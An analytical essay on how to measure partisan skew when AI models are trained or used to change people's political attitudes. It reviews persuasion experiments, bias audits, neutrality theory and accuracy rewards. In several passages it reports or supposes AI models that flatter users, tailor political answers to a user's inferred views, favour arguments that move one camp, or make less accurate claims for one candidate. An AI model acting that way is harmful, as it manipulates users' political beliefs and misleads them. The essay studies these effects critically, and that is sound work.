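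The importance score counts how often the trees split on a characteristic, giving more weight to splits near the top of a tree. In the standard software, each layer has half the weight of the one above, and the count stops after four layers, according to *Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning* (2023). The score doesn't show how much a characteristic changes the effect, or in which direction. *Variable importance for causal forests* (Bénard and Josse, 2023) describes this lack of explanation as a serious practical limitation and proposes a measure based on retraining the forest without the characteristic.

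A ranking always puts something first, even if the effects don't differ. The Canadian sample was also small for this purpose. If the researchers held out half of it, they could reliably detect a difference between two equal groups only if it was at least about 10 points, which is as large as the average gap. Lin and colleagues label both analyses exploratory, and the rankings are best treated as suggestions for new experiments.

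A difference between groups is more convincing if it recurs across experiments than if it ranks first in one country. In their reply to the referees, Lin and colleagues said that across experiments, people with more trust in AI moved further and politically involved people moved less. They found no evidence that gender, education or race mattered.

Party didn't rank first in either country, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. The Canadian forest had at least six characteristics closely related to party, including candidate preference, political orientation and warmth toward each party. When several characteristics carry similar information, the trees divide their splits among them, so each characteristic scores lower than a single measure of party would have.

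### When a point means different things

All these methods assume that a one-point difference means the same thing in both camps. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, two of the referees in the *Peer Review File*, questioned this assumption for the scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). They asked whether a rating of 80 reflects strong support for Trump with complete dislike of Harris, or complete support for Trump with a milder dislike of Harris. A rating of 50 could mean liking both candidates, disliking both or not caring.

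Lin and colleagues replied that vote choice had changed to a similar degree. People who talked with AIs supporting opposing candidates ended 2.9 points apart on the scale and about 3 percentage points apart in the share choosing Harris. This supports using the scale to measure the average effect, but a point could still correspond to a larger change of mind in one camp than in the other.

Suppose camp A's supporters use the whole survey scale, while camp B's avoid extreme answers. The same change of mind might then appear as a 5-point shift in camp A and a 3-point shift in camp B. A reward for attitude change would be higher for camp A, so training would favor arguments that work on A, even though the camps differ only in how they answer surveys.

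The choice of units can reverse a comparison. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 50% to 60% in camp A and from 80% to 88% in camp B. Camp A gained more percentage points (10 versus 8), but the odds of support (supporters divided by everyone else) rose more in camp B (83% versus 50%). Both measures are valid, so researchers who report that one camp moved further should check whether the result holds in several units. If a given rating means the same thing to both camps, it also helps to compare members who started at the same rating, because the result then depends less on whether a one-point change represents the same shift in attitude everywhere on the scale.

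### Measurement after release

Experiments with paid participants usually include a control group and a survey in which people state their party. A developer who measures attitude change among ordinary users has to create both or find substitutes for them.

The developer can give a small, random share of users a version of the model without the training, as a control group. With 2 million users split evenly between two camps, a 1% control group could let the developer reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 points. But each camp needs its own baseline. Suppose the AI has no effect, while a news story moves camp A by 3 points and doesn't affect camp B. The average change in the control group is then 1.5 points. A developer who subtracts 1.5 from everyone's change will wrongly conclude that the AI moved A by 1.5 points and B by −1.5.

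Users choose whether to discuss politics, and those who do may be unusual. Lin and colleagues expect that campaigns would find it very hard to get opponents to talk with their chatbots, and say that people who volunteer for AI studies may be easier to persuade. If the camp A users who discuss politics are mostly undecided and the camp B users who do are mostly committed, A's users will move further even if the two camps' supporters are equally responsive overall. The estimate would still be correct for the people who produce the reward.

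A model trained to change attitudes might also bring up politics more often, so the users who discuss politics with it would differ from those who do so with the control version. To keep the comparison fair, the developer would have to survey users in both groups whether or not they talked about politics.

84% of Lin and colleagues' American participants returned for a follow-up survey, on average 41 days later. Ordinary users have less reason to answer such a survey, and their willingness may depend on how they felt about the conversation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the strongest warning of bias reduced people's willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions by a fifth of a standard deviation.

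Suppose that in each camp 60% of users move 5 points and the rest don't move, so both camps move 3 points on average. If everyone in camp A answers but all the unmoved users in camp B quit, B will appear to have moved 5 points. The developer can look for signs of this by comparing response rates across camps and between the trained and control versions. Persuading a random sample of the missing users to answer would help correct the error.

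**Guessing party from text.** A developer who doesn't ask about party might infer it from what users write. Wrong guesses mix the camps together and make them look more alike. If the guess is right with probability $a$ for members of two equal camps, and errors are unrelated to how far people move, then

$$\text{measured difference} = (2a - 1) \times \text{true difference}$$

If guesses about which camp people belong to are 80% accurate, a true difference of 4 points between the camps appears as 2.4. Detecting a true difference of 1 point would then take about 78,000 people, instead of the 28,000 needed with perfect accuracy. A Republican who has just accepted a liberal argument may write more like a Democrat, so a guess based on the whole conversation could put the most persuaded people in the wrong camp. The developer can avoid this by using only text from before the AI's first reply.

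**Repeated conversations.** A difference too small for an experiment to detect can build up. Suppose each weekly conversation moves camp A 0.2 points further than camp B, and 90% of the accumulated difference survives from one week to the next. The difference then levels off at 2 points:

$$\frac{0.2}{1 - 0.9} = 2$$

Surveys before and after each conversation would measure only the weekly difference of 0.2 points. Adding these differences up over a year would give 10.4 points, more than five times the real difference, because the total leaves out what people forget between conversations. To measure the lasting difference, the developer would need to keep the same users in the control group for months and assign everyone to a camp at the start, because some people will later change sides.

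## Four meanings of partisan skew

A critic who accuses an AI system of partisan skew could be making any of four complaints:

- Unequal treatment: the model behaves differently toward users or positions that differ only in their politics.
- Unequal movement: conversations with the model shift one camp further than the other.
- Net displacement: the average opinion of all users moves toward one side.
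- Departure from a fair procedure: users end up somewhere other than where balanced deliberation would have taken them.

Anyone can look for unequal treatment by reading the model's replies. Unequal movement and net displacement concern users' opinions, so detecting them takes surveys and a control group. To detect a departure from a fair procedure, researchers also need to estimate how a fair discussion would have affected users' opinions.

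### Cases where the standards disagree

Suppose two camps of equal size start on opposite sides of a proposal, with camp A low on the scale and camp B high. A plus sign means movement up the scale.

| Case | Shift in A | Shift in B | Difference in distance moved | Net displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps move up | +3 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| The camps converge unevenly | +6 | −2 | 4 | +2 |
| The camps converge evenly | +4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

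If both camps move up by 3 points, a developer who checks only whether they moved equally far will find no skew, even if the proposal has gained a majority. A summed reward tends to produce uneven convergence when one camp is more responsive. This can happen even if the model treats everyone identically.

Convergence by equal amounts passes both tests based on shifts. But suppose the model produced it by giving camp A's users detailed counterarguments while telling camp B's users only that people like them were changing their minds. The survey results would look balanced even though the model treated the camps unequally, since only camp A's users would have received reasons they could examine and reject.

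Equal convergence by both camps can also differ from the result of a fair procedure. Suppose a well-run discussion would move A 6 points and B 2, because A's supporters had heard fewer of the relevant arguments. A model that moves each camp 4 points then leaves A 2 points short of the fair result and moves B 2 points past it.

When the camps differ in size, equal movement toward each other shifts the average toward the smaller camp's side. If 70% of users belong to camp A and 30% to camp B, B would have to move 7 points for every 3 that A moves to keep the average still. A developer whose users lean toward one party therefore has to choose between equal movement and an unchanged average.

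### Neutral aims and neutral effects

Political philosophers have long disagreed about what it means for a government to be neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites John Rawls, who wrote that neutrality may mean the state does nothing intended to promote one comprehensive doctrine (a person's overall view of what is good and right) over another. This is neutrality of aim, whereas neutrality of effect requires that the state's actions not make one view more successful than its rivals.

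In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten argues that standards based on intentions permit too much. In his example, legislators make the majority's religion official because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority, without judging whether the religion is true. They don't aim to promote the religion, but the policy still looks like plain favoritism. Similarly, a developer with no partisan aim could adopt a summed reward to reduce polarization. The reward doesn't include party, but most of the attitude change may come from one party's supporters.

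Neutrality of effect has the opposite problem, because almost nothing satisfies it. Patten points out that boring or unpopular ways of life have more trouble keeping their followers when people have basic liberties than when a system locks them in, and liberals don't think they owe those ways of life compensation. Similarly, an informative conversation can hardly avoid moving some people more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* says that defenders of state neutrality usually mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, and cites a 2001 argument by Wall that they do so too quickly.

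Effects may deserve more weight in judging a persuasive AI than in judging a government. Patten argues that a view can succeed by gaining adherents or by becoming easier to live by, a distinction adapted from Joseph Raz, a leading critic of liberal neutrality. Most laws change the number of adherents only as a side effect. An attitude-change reward trains the model to change people's views, so a developer can't dismiss the result as incidental.

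Fisher and colleagues object that both standards are hard to apply in practice because nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intent and the consequences of a decision are uncertain. Both problems seem smaller for AI rewards. An auditor with access to the reward can see what it measures, though not why the developer chose it, and a randomized experiment can estimate the reward's effect on opinions.

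Patten instead proposes neutrality of treatment, under which a policy is neutral if it accommodates rival views equally, whatever the results. Suppose a council lets any group book a public field. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want cricket, so cricket never gets going. The council has still treated the two sports equally. But if it builds an expensive lacrosse facility and provides nothing comparable for other sports, it has not been neutral, even though anyone may use the facility.

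A model that gives everyone the same replies could resemble either the field or the lacrosse facility. If its replies draw evenly on the arguments for each side, it resembles the field, and any unequal movement is like the shortage of cricketers. But if training has filled the replies with arguments that work on camp A, the model is like the lacrosse facility and hinders A's view more than B's, even though both camps read the same text.

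### What each standard protects

Equal treatment is the standard a developer can control most directly, and it doesn't make the developer responsible for how persuadable people are. But it leaves open what counts as equal. Fisher and colleagues distinguish uniform neutrality, where the model responds the same way to everyone, from reflective neutrality, where it mirrors each user's politics. A chatbot that agreed with everyone would apply one rule to both camps but tell them opposite things, which Fisher and colleagues warn may reinforce people's biases. A chatbot that refused every political question would also treat the camps equally, but it wouldn't help either camp with those questions.

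Requiring equal movement protects a camp whose members trust the AI more or have fewer counterarguments ready. Without that requirement, the camp would lose supporters to the other side, even if nobody intended it. But a developer might equalize the shifts by withholding good arguments from the more responsive camp or by pressing harder on the one that resists. The standard also gives no reason to object when everyone moves the same way. And if one camp starts out more mistaken, its larger shift may just be movement toward the truth.

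Net displacement comes closest to what decides elections and referendums. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) lists, among the main worries about AI influence, the risk that political bias could shift the balance of support undemocratically. But a rule against any displacement gives special status to people's current views. Fisher and colleagues argue that inaction tends to favor the stronger side and that moderate views are also a political position, so neither the current average nor the middle of the scale is a neutral reference point.

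A fair-procedure standard doesn't require deciding which opinion people should end up with. People who disagree about a carbon tax might still agree that opponents should hear each other out and question experts from both sides. If opinion then moves, even mostly in one camp, neither side has an obvious complaint. But the standard depends on the quality of the procedure, and nobody has run such a procedure for most issues.

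Given these conflicts, it makes sense to report how far a model departs from each standard instead of calling it neutral or biased. Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Patten likewise treats neutrality as a strong reason that other considerations can sometimes override.

### What current tests and rules cover

Most current tests of political bias in AI look for unequal treatment. They compare the model's outputs and don't survey users, so they can't detect unequal movement or net displacement.

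AI developers mostly test for political bias by varying the request. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports that OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts with five political slants and grades the answers for bias, while Anthropic asks its models to argue opposing positions in paired prompts. Both tests use single messages. In their published accounts, neither company states how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

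Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used a similar idea to train a model. They wrote matched prompts about left- and right-coded subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Their method works in four steps:

1. For each training topic, a language model writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning reply to serve as reference points.
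2. A judge, also a language model, places each new reply between them on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 3 earns the most.
3. The judge also scores how helpful the reply is, and the reward multiplies the two scores. A useless reply earns nothing, however balanced it is.
4. A separate set of prompts rewards helpfulness alone, which discourages the model from achieving balance by hedging.

Training on about 1,000 prompts raised the small model Qwen3-14B from 20.9% to 61.5% on a measure of balanced framing, and from 51.6% to 95.1% on a measure of helpfulness. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on balanced framing and 76.3% on helpfulness. Qwen3-14B's score on a paired-request test published by other researchers also rose after training, from 82% to 98%.

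The helpfulness measure, "Helpfulness Consistency", can miss unequal treatment of the two sides because the judge grades each reply separately and the researchers average the grades. If the grades are evenly spaced, a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50%, the same as a model that half-helps both. A score of 95.1% leaves little room for a large imbalance, but a model with a middling score could still have one. Separately, the training method's reward for balance depends on the reference replies. If the left-leaning replies are milder than the right-leaning ones, the model learns to treat an off-center position as balanced.

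Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint between left and right on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people deliberate and recommend policies, or of a simulated assembly of language models. This standard would rest on a fair procedure instead of equal treatment, and developers would need separate evidence that a simulated assembly is fair.

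Matched requests don't reveal whether a model treats matched users equally. To test this, Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. The scripted user revealed an opinion through small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Only the opinion varied. On abortion, language-model judges scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases):

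| System | Answers that took no position | Lowest and highest average answer across user groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers for most groups |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 and the three systems below it gave more liberal answers to liberal users and more conservative answers to conservative ones, although the averages for those three cover only the minority of questions they answered. Claude gave its own view in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. A single bias score would conceal these differences, because a system that always refuses, one that always gives a balanced view and one that tells each side what it wants to hear could all average 5.

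All six systems readily adapted their answers to the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza. On climate change and Nazism, five took the same position with every user. Timoneda concludes that the systems' restraint on political questions comes from their developers' choices rather than an inability to adapt.

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) measured how often four open models accepted arguments from simulated users of different political orientations who defended the same positions. After adjustment for other differences, the models accepted arguments from left-wing users 13.6 percentage points more often than from right-wing users. Even when the position was conservative, left-wing users succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for radical right-wing users.

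The users in this experiment differed in their arguments as well as their politics. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it extends the power of the state. Reviewers checked samples of the arguments for comparable quality, but the models may have reacted more to the reasoning than to the person. Training data also affected the pattern. The left-wing advantage disappeared after Elbouanani and colleagues trained the smallest model on text from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that other research places to the right of Wikipedia. After training on matching Wikipedia text, the advantage was 13.1 points.

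A model that accepts one camp's arguments and challenges the other's exposes only one camp to counterarguments. That could move one camp more than the other, but neither audit measured any real person's opinion. Users might ignore the challenges, or the model's agreement might make the camp that receives it more set in its views.

US federal rules also focus on the model. The White House's July 2025 executive order on "Preventing Woke AI" covers language models that federal agencies buy, and its neutrality principle targets partisan judgments that developers intentionally build into outputs. The principle combines a standard of aim with a standard of treatment. A developer that didn't intentionally build in such judgments would probably not violate it, even if the summed reward moved one party's opinions further than the other's.

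### Comparing AI with deliberation

DeliberationBench is unusual because it measures people's opinions and compares the changes with those from a fair procedure, deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random, representative sample of citizens and give them vetted, balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small moderated or structured groups and question competing experts. The organizers then survey them again.

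Hewitt and colleagues used results from four polls of Americans held between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. The polls covered 65 proposals. More than half were about how chatbots should behave, and the rest were about taxes, benefits, climate and energy, and voting. The researchers left out subjects such as immigration, where relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

They then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, while the rest talked with it about travel. The models were given no instruction to persuade, and in the political conversations they were told only not to reveal their name or maker. Participants were encouraged to treat the models as discussion partners. The conversations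 lasted ten minutes on average.

About 44% of the people who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for the political proposals and 1.30 for those about chatbots. These averages count the size of each change from before to after, regardless of direction, so they include the ordinary inconsistency of people's answers.

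The main test compared averages for each proposal. Conversations with AI tended to raise support for the proposals where deliberation had raised it. The association was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), and remained so within groups defined by party and by initial attitude. The travel group showed no significant association. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because the travel group was only a third as large and the researchers report no direct test of the difference between the two associations.

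The average distance between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls (p = 0.02), but showed no detectable change in the AI conversations (a rise of 0.03, p = 0.71). The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.13 and 0.08, so if the two results are independent, the 0.34-point difference between them is a little over two standard errors from zero. The spread of opinion also fell by 0.13 points after deliberation and rose by 0.10 to 0.11 after the AI conversations, though the rise wasn't clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

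An invented example shows how AI can match the polls' average shifts without narrowing the gap. Republicans start at 4 on a proposal and Democrats at 7:

| | Republicans | Democrats | Average shift | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After deliberation | 5.0 | 7.4 | +0.7 | 2.4 |
| After talking with AI | 4.7 | 7.7 | +0.7 | 3.0 |

The AI and deliberation produce the same net displacement. The AI does better by the standard of equal movement, because it moves both parties by 0.7 while deliberation moves Republicans more than twice as far as Democrats. By the fair-procedure standard, the AI moves Republicans too little and Democrats too much.

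Hewitt and colleagues accept this kind of one-sided movement when it comes from a fair process, since talking with people who disagree isn't part of either party's agenda. They suggest that the AI conversations may have failed to narrow the gap because chatbots are more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this. A chatbot user also never meets anyone from the other side, which may matter as much as the arguments.

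The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated them quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment. So people's ratings of a conversation may be a poor guide to how it influences them.

The benchmark has limits as a measure of fairness. Someone has to choose the briefing materials and experts for each poll, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this neutrally. Their data come only from the United States, and the polls will go out of date. A correlation also ignores the size of the shifts, so it would be perfect even if AI moved every average three times as far as deliberation did, in the same directions.

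They advise against using the benchmark as a training target. AI might change minds through different mechanisms from deliberation, even when the results agree. It might also sometimes do better, for example by supplying a fact the poll's participants never heard. Training a model to match the polls would penalize that improvement. It would also reward the model for reaching the right averages by flattery or pressure, without the exchange of reasons that made the polls a fair standard.

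## Whether uneven movement toward accurate beliefs is partisan skew

A developer who rewards movement toward correct answers has an obvious defense if one party's supporters do most of the moving: they had further to go. The defense has three premises:

1. Some politically charged questions have well-supported answers.
2. The camps start at different distances from those answers.
3. The same evidence moves people further if they start further away.

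If all three hold, a model can give everyone the same evidence and still move one camp much more than the other. The camp that moves most ends up with more accurate beliefs, so its members seem to have little reason to object.

The first premise is true of some questions. Fraud did not change the outcome of the 2020 US presidential election, and human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. But many disputes, such as whether to ban assault weapons, depend partly on values, so evidence alone can't settle them.

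It is easy to confirm that one party is further from the accurate answer on a given topic. In 2023, the pollster Ipsos found that 82% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans believed human activity was the main cause of climate change. This doesn't show that Republicans are wrong more often in general, since Democrats could be further from the accurate answers on other questions.

The third premise is the least certain, because people who are further from the answer may also be more sure of themselves.

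### Distance and uptake

It helps to separate how far a camp moves from how much of its error it corrects:

$$s_g = k_g\,(T - m_g)$$

Here $s_g$ is the camp's shift, $T$ is the correct answer, $m_g$ is the camp's average before the conversation, and $k_g$ is its uptake, the share of its error that the conversation removes. Suppose the answer is 70, camp A averages 60 and camp B 40. If everyone moves 30% of the way to the answer, A shifts 3 points and B shifts 9.

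Limiting both camps to a 3-point shift would make them move equally, but it would leave B 27 points from the answer instead of 21. Equal movement can also hide a difference between the camps. If B is more certain and moves only 10% of the way to the answer, both camps shift by 3 points even though B responded much less to the evidence.

| Case | Shift in A | Shift in B | B's remaining error | Gap between camps | Net displacement toward A's side |
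|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps move 30% of the way | 3 | 9 | 21 | 14 | 6 |
| Same, with both shifts capped at 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| A moves 30% of the way, B moves 10% | 3 | 3 | 27 | 20 | 3 |

The last two cases produce identical survey results, so a developer can't tell from the shifts alone whether the model gave B weaker evidence or B discounted the evidence it got.

How much more certain would B have to be? If people combine their existing belief with new evidence by Bayes' rule, and both have bell-curve uncertainty, then

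$$k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the person's uncertainty and $\tau$ is the imprecision of the evidence. For the same evidence to produce an uptake of 30% in A and 10% in B, B's uncertainty has to be about half of A's. That isn't necessarily unreasonable. Someone who has already studied a question should move less than someone who hasn't. But B is further from the answer, so either its earlier evidence was misleading or its certainty was unearned.

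The defense also assumes that everyone gets the same evidence. But training on a summed reward would favor arguments that work on B, because raising uptake by one percentage point adds 0.3 points of movement in B and only 0.1 in A. The model would then address A's errors less than a model that treated both camps alike.

### Committed believers

Conspiracy theories are a useful test of the third premise because believers start so far from the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers talk with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against each person's own theory using evidence tailored to their reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%. The researchers add in a Slovenian magazine article, *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, that the AI also worked on theories about COVID-19 and the 2020 election, and on people who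 were fully convinced at the start. About a quarter of the people who discussed their theory with the AI moved from above to below 50 on the 0–100 belief scale, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*.

*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper, but the main finding looks sound. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. In the corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, the main sample falls to 2,044 people and the effect remains about 20%. Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results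 in two experiments.

Election denial is closer to the case that matters here because the people who believe it are mostly from one party. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues recruited Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that fraud had changed the 2020 result. In the first experiment, an AI that answered their specific claims with evidence lowered this rating by 3.7 points more than an AI that merely told them they were wrong. In the second, the evidence-based AI lowered the rating by 3.6 points compared with a chat about cats and dogs.

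These shifts are small compared with how far participants were from the correct answer. The comparison groups averaged about 79, so if the correct answer is 0, the conversations removed roughly 5% of the error. That is about a quarter of the proportional effect in the conspiracy study. The two studies used different questions and samples, but the difference in their results is a reason not to assume that conversations reduce error by the same proportion on every topic.

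The abstract of *Dialogues on Democracy* reports that the strongest deniers had the largest decreases, which would support the third premise. The supplement gives much weaker support. It compares "die-hards" with other participants, and one column of the comparison seems to have slipped by a row. With the rows realigned, the tailored AI had these effects:

| Experiment and belief | Die-hards | Others |
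|---|---|---|
| First, fraud changed the result | −4.2 | −3.3 |
| First, the person's own fraud claim | −6.2 | −2.8 |
| Second, fraud changed the result | −4.1 | −3.3 |
| Second, the person's own fraud claim | −2.9 | −5.2 |

Each estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 to 2 points, so none of the differences is clear, and the last one is in the opposite direction. Hopkins and colleagues modelled the effect across the whole range of starting beliefs and concluded that it didn't depend on where people began. In one simpler model, the effect on the overall fraud belief was smaller among people who started higher (p = .03).

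Committed believers do respond to evidence, but these experiments don't establish that they move further than others. This was hard to test because everyone in the sample already believed in fraud to some extent, and few were close enough to the correct answer to serve as a comparison.

### False beliefs in both parties

An experiment that tests only one party's errors can't show whether both parties respond equally to evidence. *Artificial Influence?* tested errors on both sides among 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief. Participants talked with GPT-4o for five rounds or five minutes. The researchers told each participant that they were talking with ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson.

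One of the researchers reports in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) that people became less certain of every false belief associated with Democrats and most of those associated with Republicans. The exceptions were beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. Overall, 29% of participants switched from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one.

Both exceptions are on the Republican side, as we would expect if Republicans are less persuaded on topics where they distrust the experts. But finding no effect on two topics doesn't establish a difference between the parties, especially if few participants held those beliefs. Republicans also gave up other false beliefs, including the belief in widespread election fraud, so party alone can't explain the exceptions.

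Other experiments on climate change have had mixed results. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* reports two, with 949 and 333 people. In the first, skeptics became less confident in their views and somewhat more willing to act. The second also found modest gains in support for climate proposals. However, the effects on skepticism were small and varied between the experiments.

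Together, the dialogue experiments support a weaker version of the third premise. Evidence moves people on both sides of politics who are far from the answer, often by a meaningful amount. Nobody has shown that each camp corrects the same share of its error, and a developer would need to show that to explain a 9-to-3 split solely by how far each camp started from the answer.

### Who decides the answers

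A critic could accept all of this and still distrust the answer key. Developers would probably take their answers from academics, fact-checkers and government agencies, and one party may regard all three as allies of the other. If those institutions lean to one side, their mistakes will tend to favor that side, and averaging over many questions won't remove the bias. The reward would then count movement toward those mistakes as movement toward accurate beliefs.

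Suppose the key gives 70 in the earlier example but the truth is 55. With an uptake of 30%, B still moves closer to the truth, from 40 to 49, but A moves further from it, from 60 to 63. The reward counts both shifts as corrections, and no survey of the users would reveal the mistake.

The reply is that the objection applies only to particular answers, and that some answers are still better supported than others. A developer can publish the answer key, leave out questions on which competent experts disagree, and give a range when the evidence doesn't support a single number. In the example, a range of 50 to 75 would give no reward for moving A.

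People sometimes hold firm beliefs about questions that have no answer yet. The conspiracy study's team tested an AI on such questions, using theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, starting days after the first event and shortly after the second. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the AI lowered people's confidence in their theories by about 7 points. When facts were scarce, it mostly warned against jumping to conclusions and questioned the evidence for the person's theory. At that early stage, a reward could likewise score whether people's confidence fits the available evidence, without declaring an answer.

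### Facts that carry values with them

Even a correct answer key can be used to change people's views on questions it doesn't cover. Goel contrasts the claim that immigrants commit more crimes than US citizens with the view that there is too much immigration. Crime statistics can correct the claim, but the view may also reflect concerns about fairness, scarcity or national identity, and a person can hold it without being wrong about any facts.

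*Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change, Black Lives Matter* (Barncard, 2024) describes an experiment with an earlier chatbot in which skeptics became more supportive of the scientific consensus on climate change or of the Black Lives Matter movement. The change on climate was movement toward a well-supported answer, but the change on Black Lives Matter was in support for a political movement, and calling it a correction would assume that one side is right.

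Reservations about climate change can involve both factual errors and political judgments. *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* reports the main reservations given by 1,947 people. The most common was that climate change has natural causes (15%), followed by feeling overwhelmed by the problem (10%) and worry about the economic consequences of climate policies (8%). Only the first is plainly a factual error. The costs of a policy can be estimated, but how much cost is acceptable is a political choice. A model with the goal of answering every reservation would therefore be trying to change some people's political views as well as correcting factual errors.

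A developer can reduce this problem by measuring factual beliefs separately from attitudes and rewarding the model only for making the factual beliefs more accurate. But people form attitudes partly from facts, so someone who learns that immigrants commit fewer crimes may reasonably want fewer restrictions on immigration. A shift in attitude therefore doesn't prove that the model slipped in a political argument. A large shift in attitudes with little change in factual beliefs would be more suspicious.

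In the election experiments, the tailored AI reduced belief in fraud in the 2020 election but had no detectable effect on whether people expected a fair count in 2024. So correcting a belief about one event does not necessarily change people's broader political outlook. A developer who wanted to restore trust in elections might consider that a failure.

### The choice of topics

The choice of questions may be the most serious problem for the defense, because a developer can get every answer right and still favor one side. In a mirror image of the earlier topic, the answer is 30, so camp A, at 60, is 30 points away and camp B, at 40, is 10 points away. With an uptake of 30%, A shifts down by 9 points and B by 3, for a net displacement of 6 points toward B's side.

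If a key contains eight topics like the first and two mirror images, and the camps are equal in size, the average net displacement is

$$\frac{8 \times 6 - 2 \times 6}{10} = 3.6$$

points toward A's side. Five topics of each kind would give zero. In both cases every answer is correct, everyone gets the same treatment and all the movement is toward the truth.

A reward for accurate beliefs can move one party more than the other without anyone intending it. A developer might choose topics because misinformation researchers have studied them, because they cause public harm or because many people get them wrong. Each reason is sensible, but any of them can produce a list of topics on which one party is mostly mistaken. *Dialogues on Democracy*, for instance, recruited Republicans because they held a particular belief, and an answer key built from that paper would cover only that belief.

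A supporter of accuracy rewards can reply that one camp may hold more false beliefs than the other. If B is wrong on eight of the ten most important questions, a balanced list has to leave out some of B's errors or add trivial errors of A's, which would sacrifice accuracy to look fair.

This reply works only if someone can define the full set of questions. No complete list of political facts exists, and the share on which each party is mistaken depends on how finely the questions divide a subject. One question about election fraud becomes several if the answer key covers voting machines, mail ballots and dead voters separately. A developer who wants to rely on an uneven distribution of errors should therefore fix the rule for choosing topics, such as sampling from questions that users ask, before looking at which party gets them wrong.

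### True but selective claims

Evidence can also mislead without containing anything false. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Trump AI described a proposed minimum tax on households with more than $100 million in net assets. A fact-checking model rated the passage 95 out of 100 for accuracy, with a note that it emphasized the proposal's drawbacks and made Trump's approach seem preferable. The passage was suitable as campaigning but a poor basis for a considered opinion about the tax.

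The ratings didn't penalize selective use of facts consistently either. Lin and colleagues also list a passage that credits Trump's tax reforms for economic growth. The fact-checking model rated it 25, partly for choosing facts in a biased way. So an accuracy score may or may not penalize one-sidedness.

When a question has a numerical answer, a reward for accuracy gives some protection against one-sided persuasion. Someone who starts at 60 and hears only the evidence for a high number might end at 80. If the answer is 70, that person is as far off as before, so a reward for reducing the error would be zero. But the protection covers only the questions in the answer key. A person might learn the correct threshold for a proposed tax but come away overestimating how likely the tax is to become law.

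A developer could check whether selective evidence has misled users by asking them about related facts that the AI didn't argue about. If it has, users should become more accurate on the rewarded question and less accurate on the related ones.

### False claims by the persuader

A model can also move people toward a correct answer with false arguments, or give one camp less accurate information than the other. In the *Science* study, accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Science Media Centre Spain quotes an expert who cautions that neither that study nor the one in *Nature* claims that inaccurate information is itself more persuasive.

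Lin and colleagues found that the AI's accuracy depended on which candidate it argued for, although they told it to stay truthful. In the United States, the pro-Trump AI's claims scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris AI's on a 100-point accuracy scale. The gap was 6.3 points in Poland, where the less accurate AI argued for Karol Nawrocki. In Canada, their estimates imply that the AI arguing for Pierre Poilievre scored about 2 points lower with the standard instructions and about 7 points lower when they told it not to use facts and evidence.

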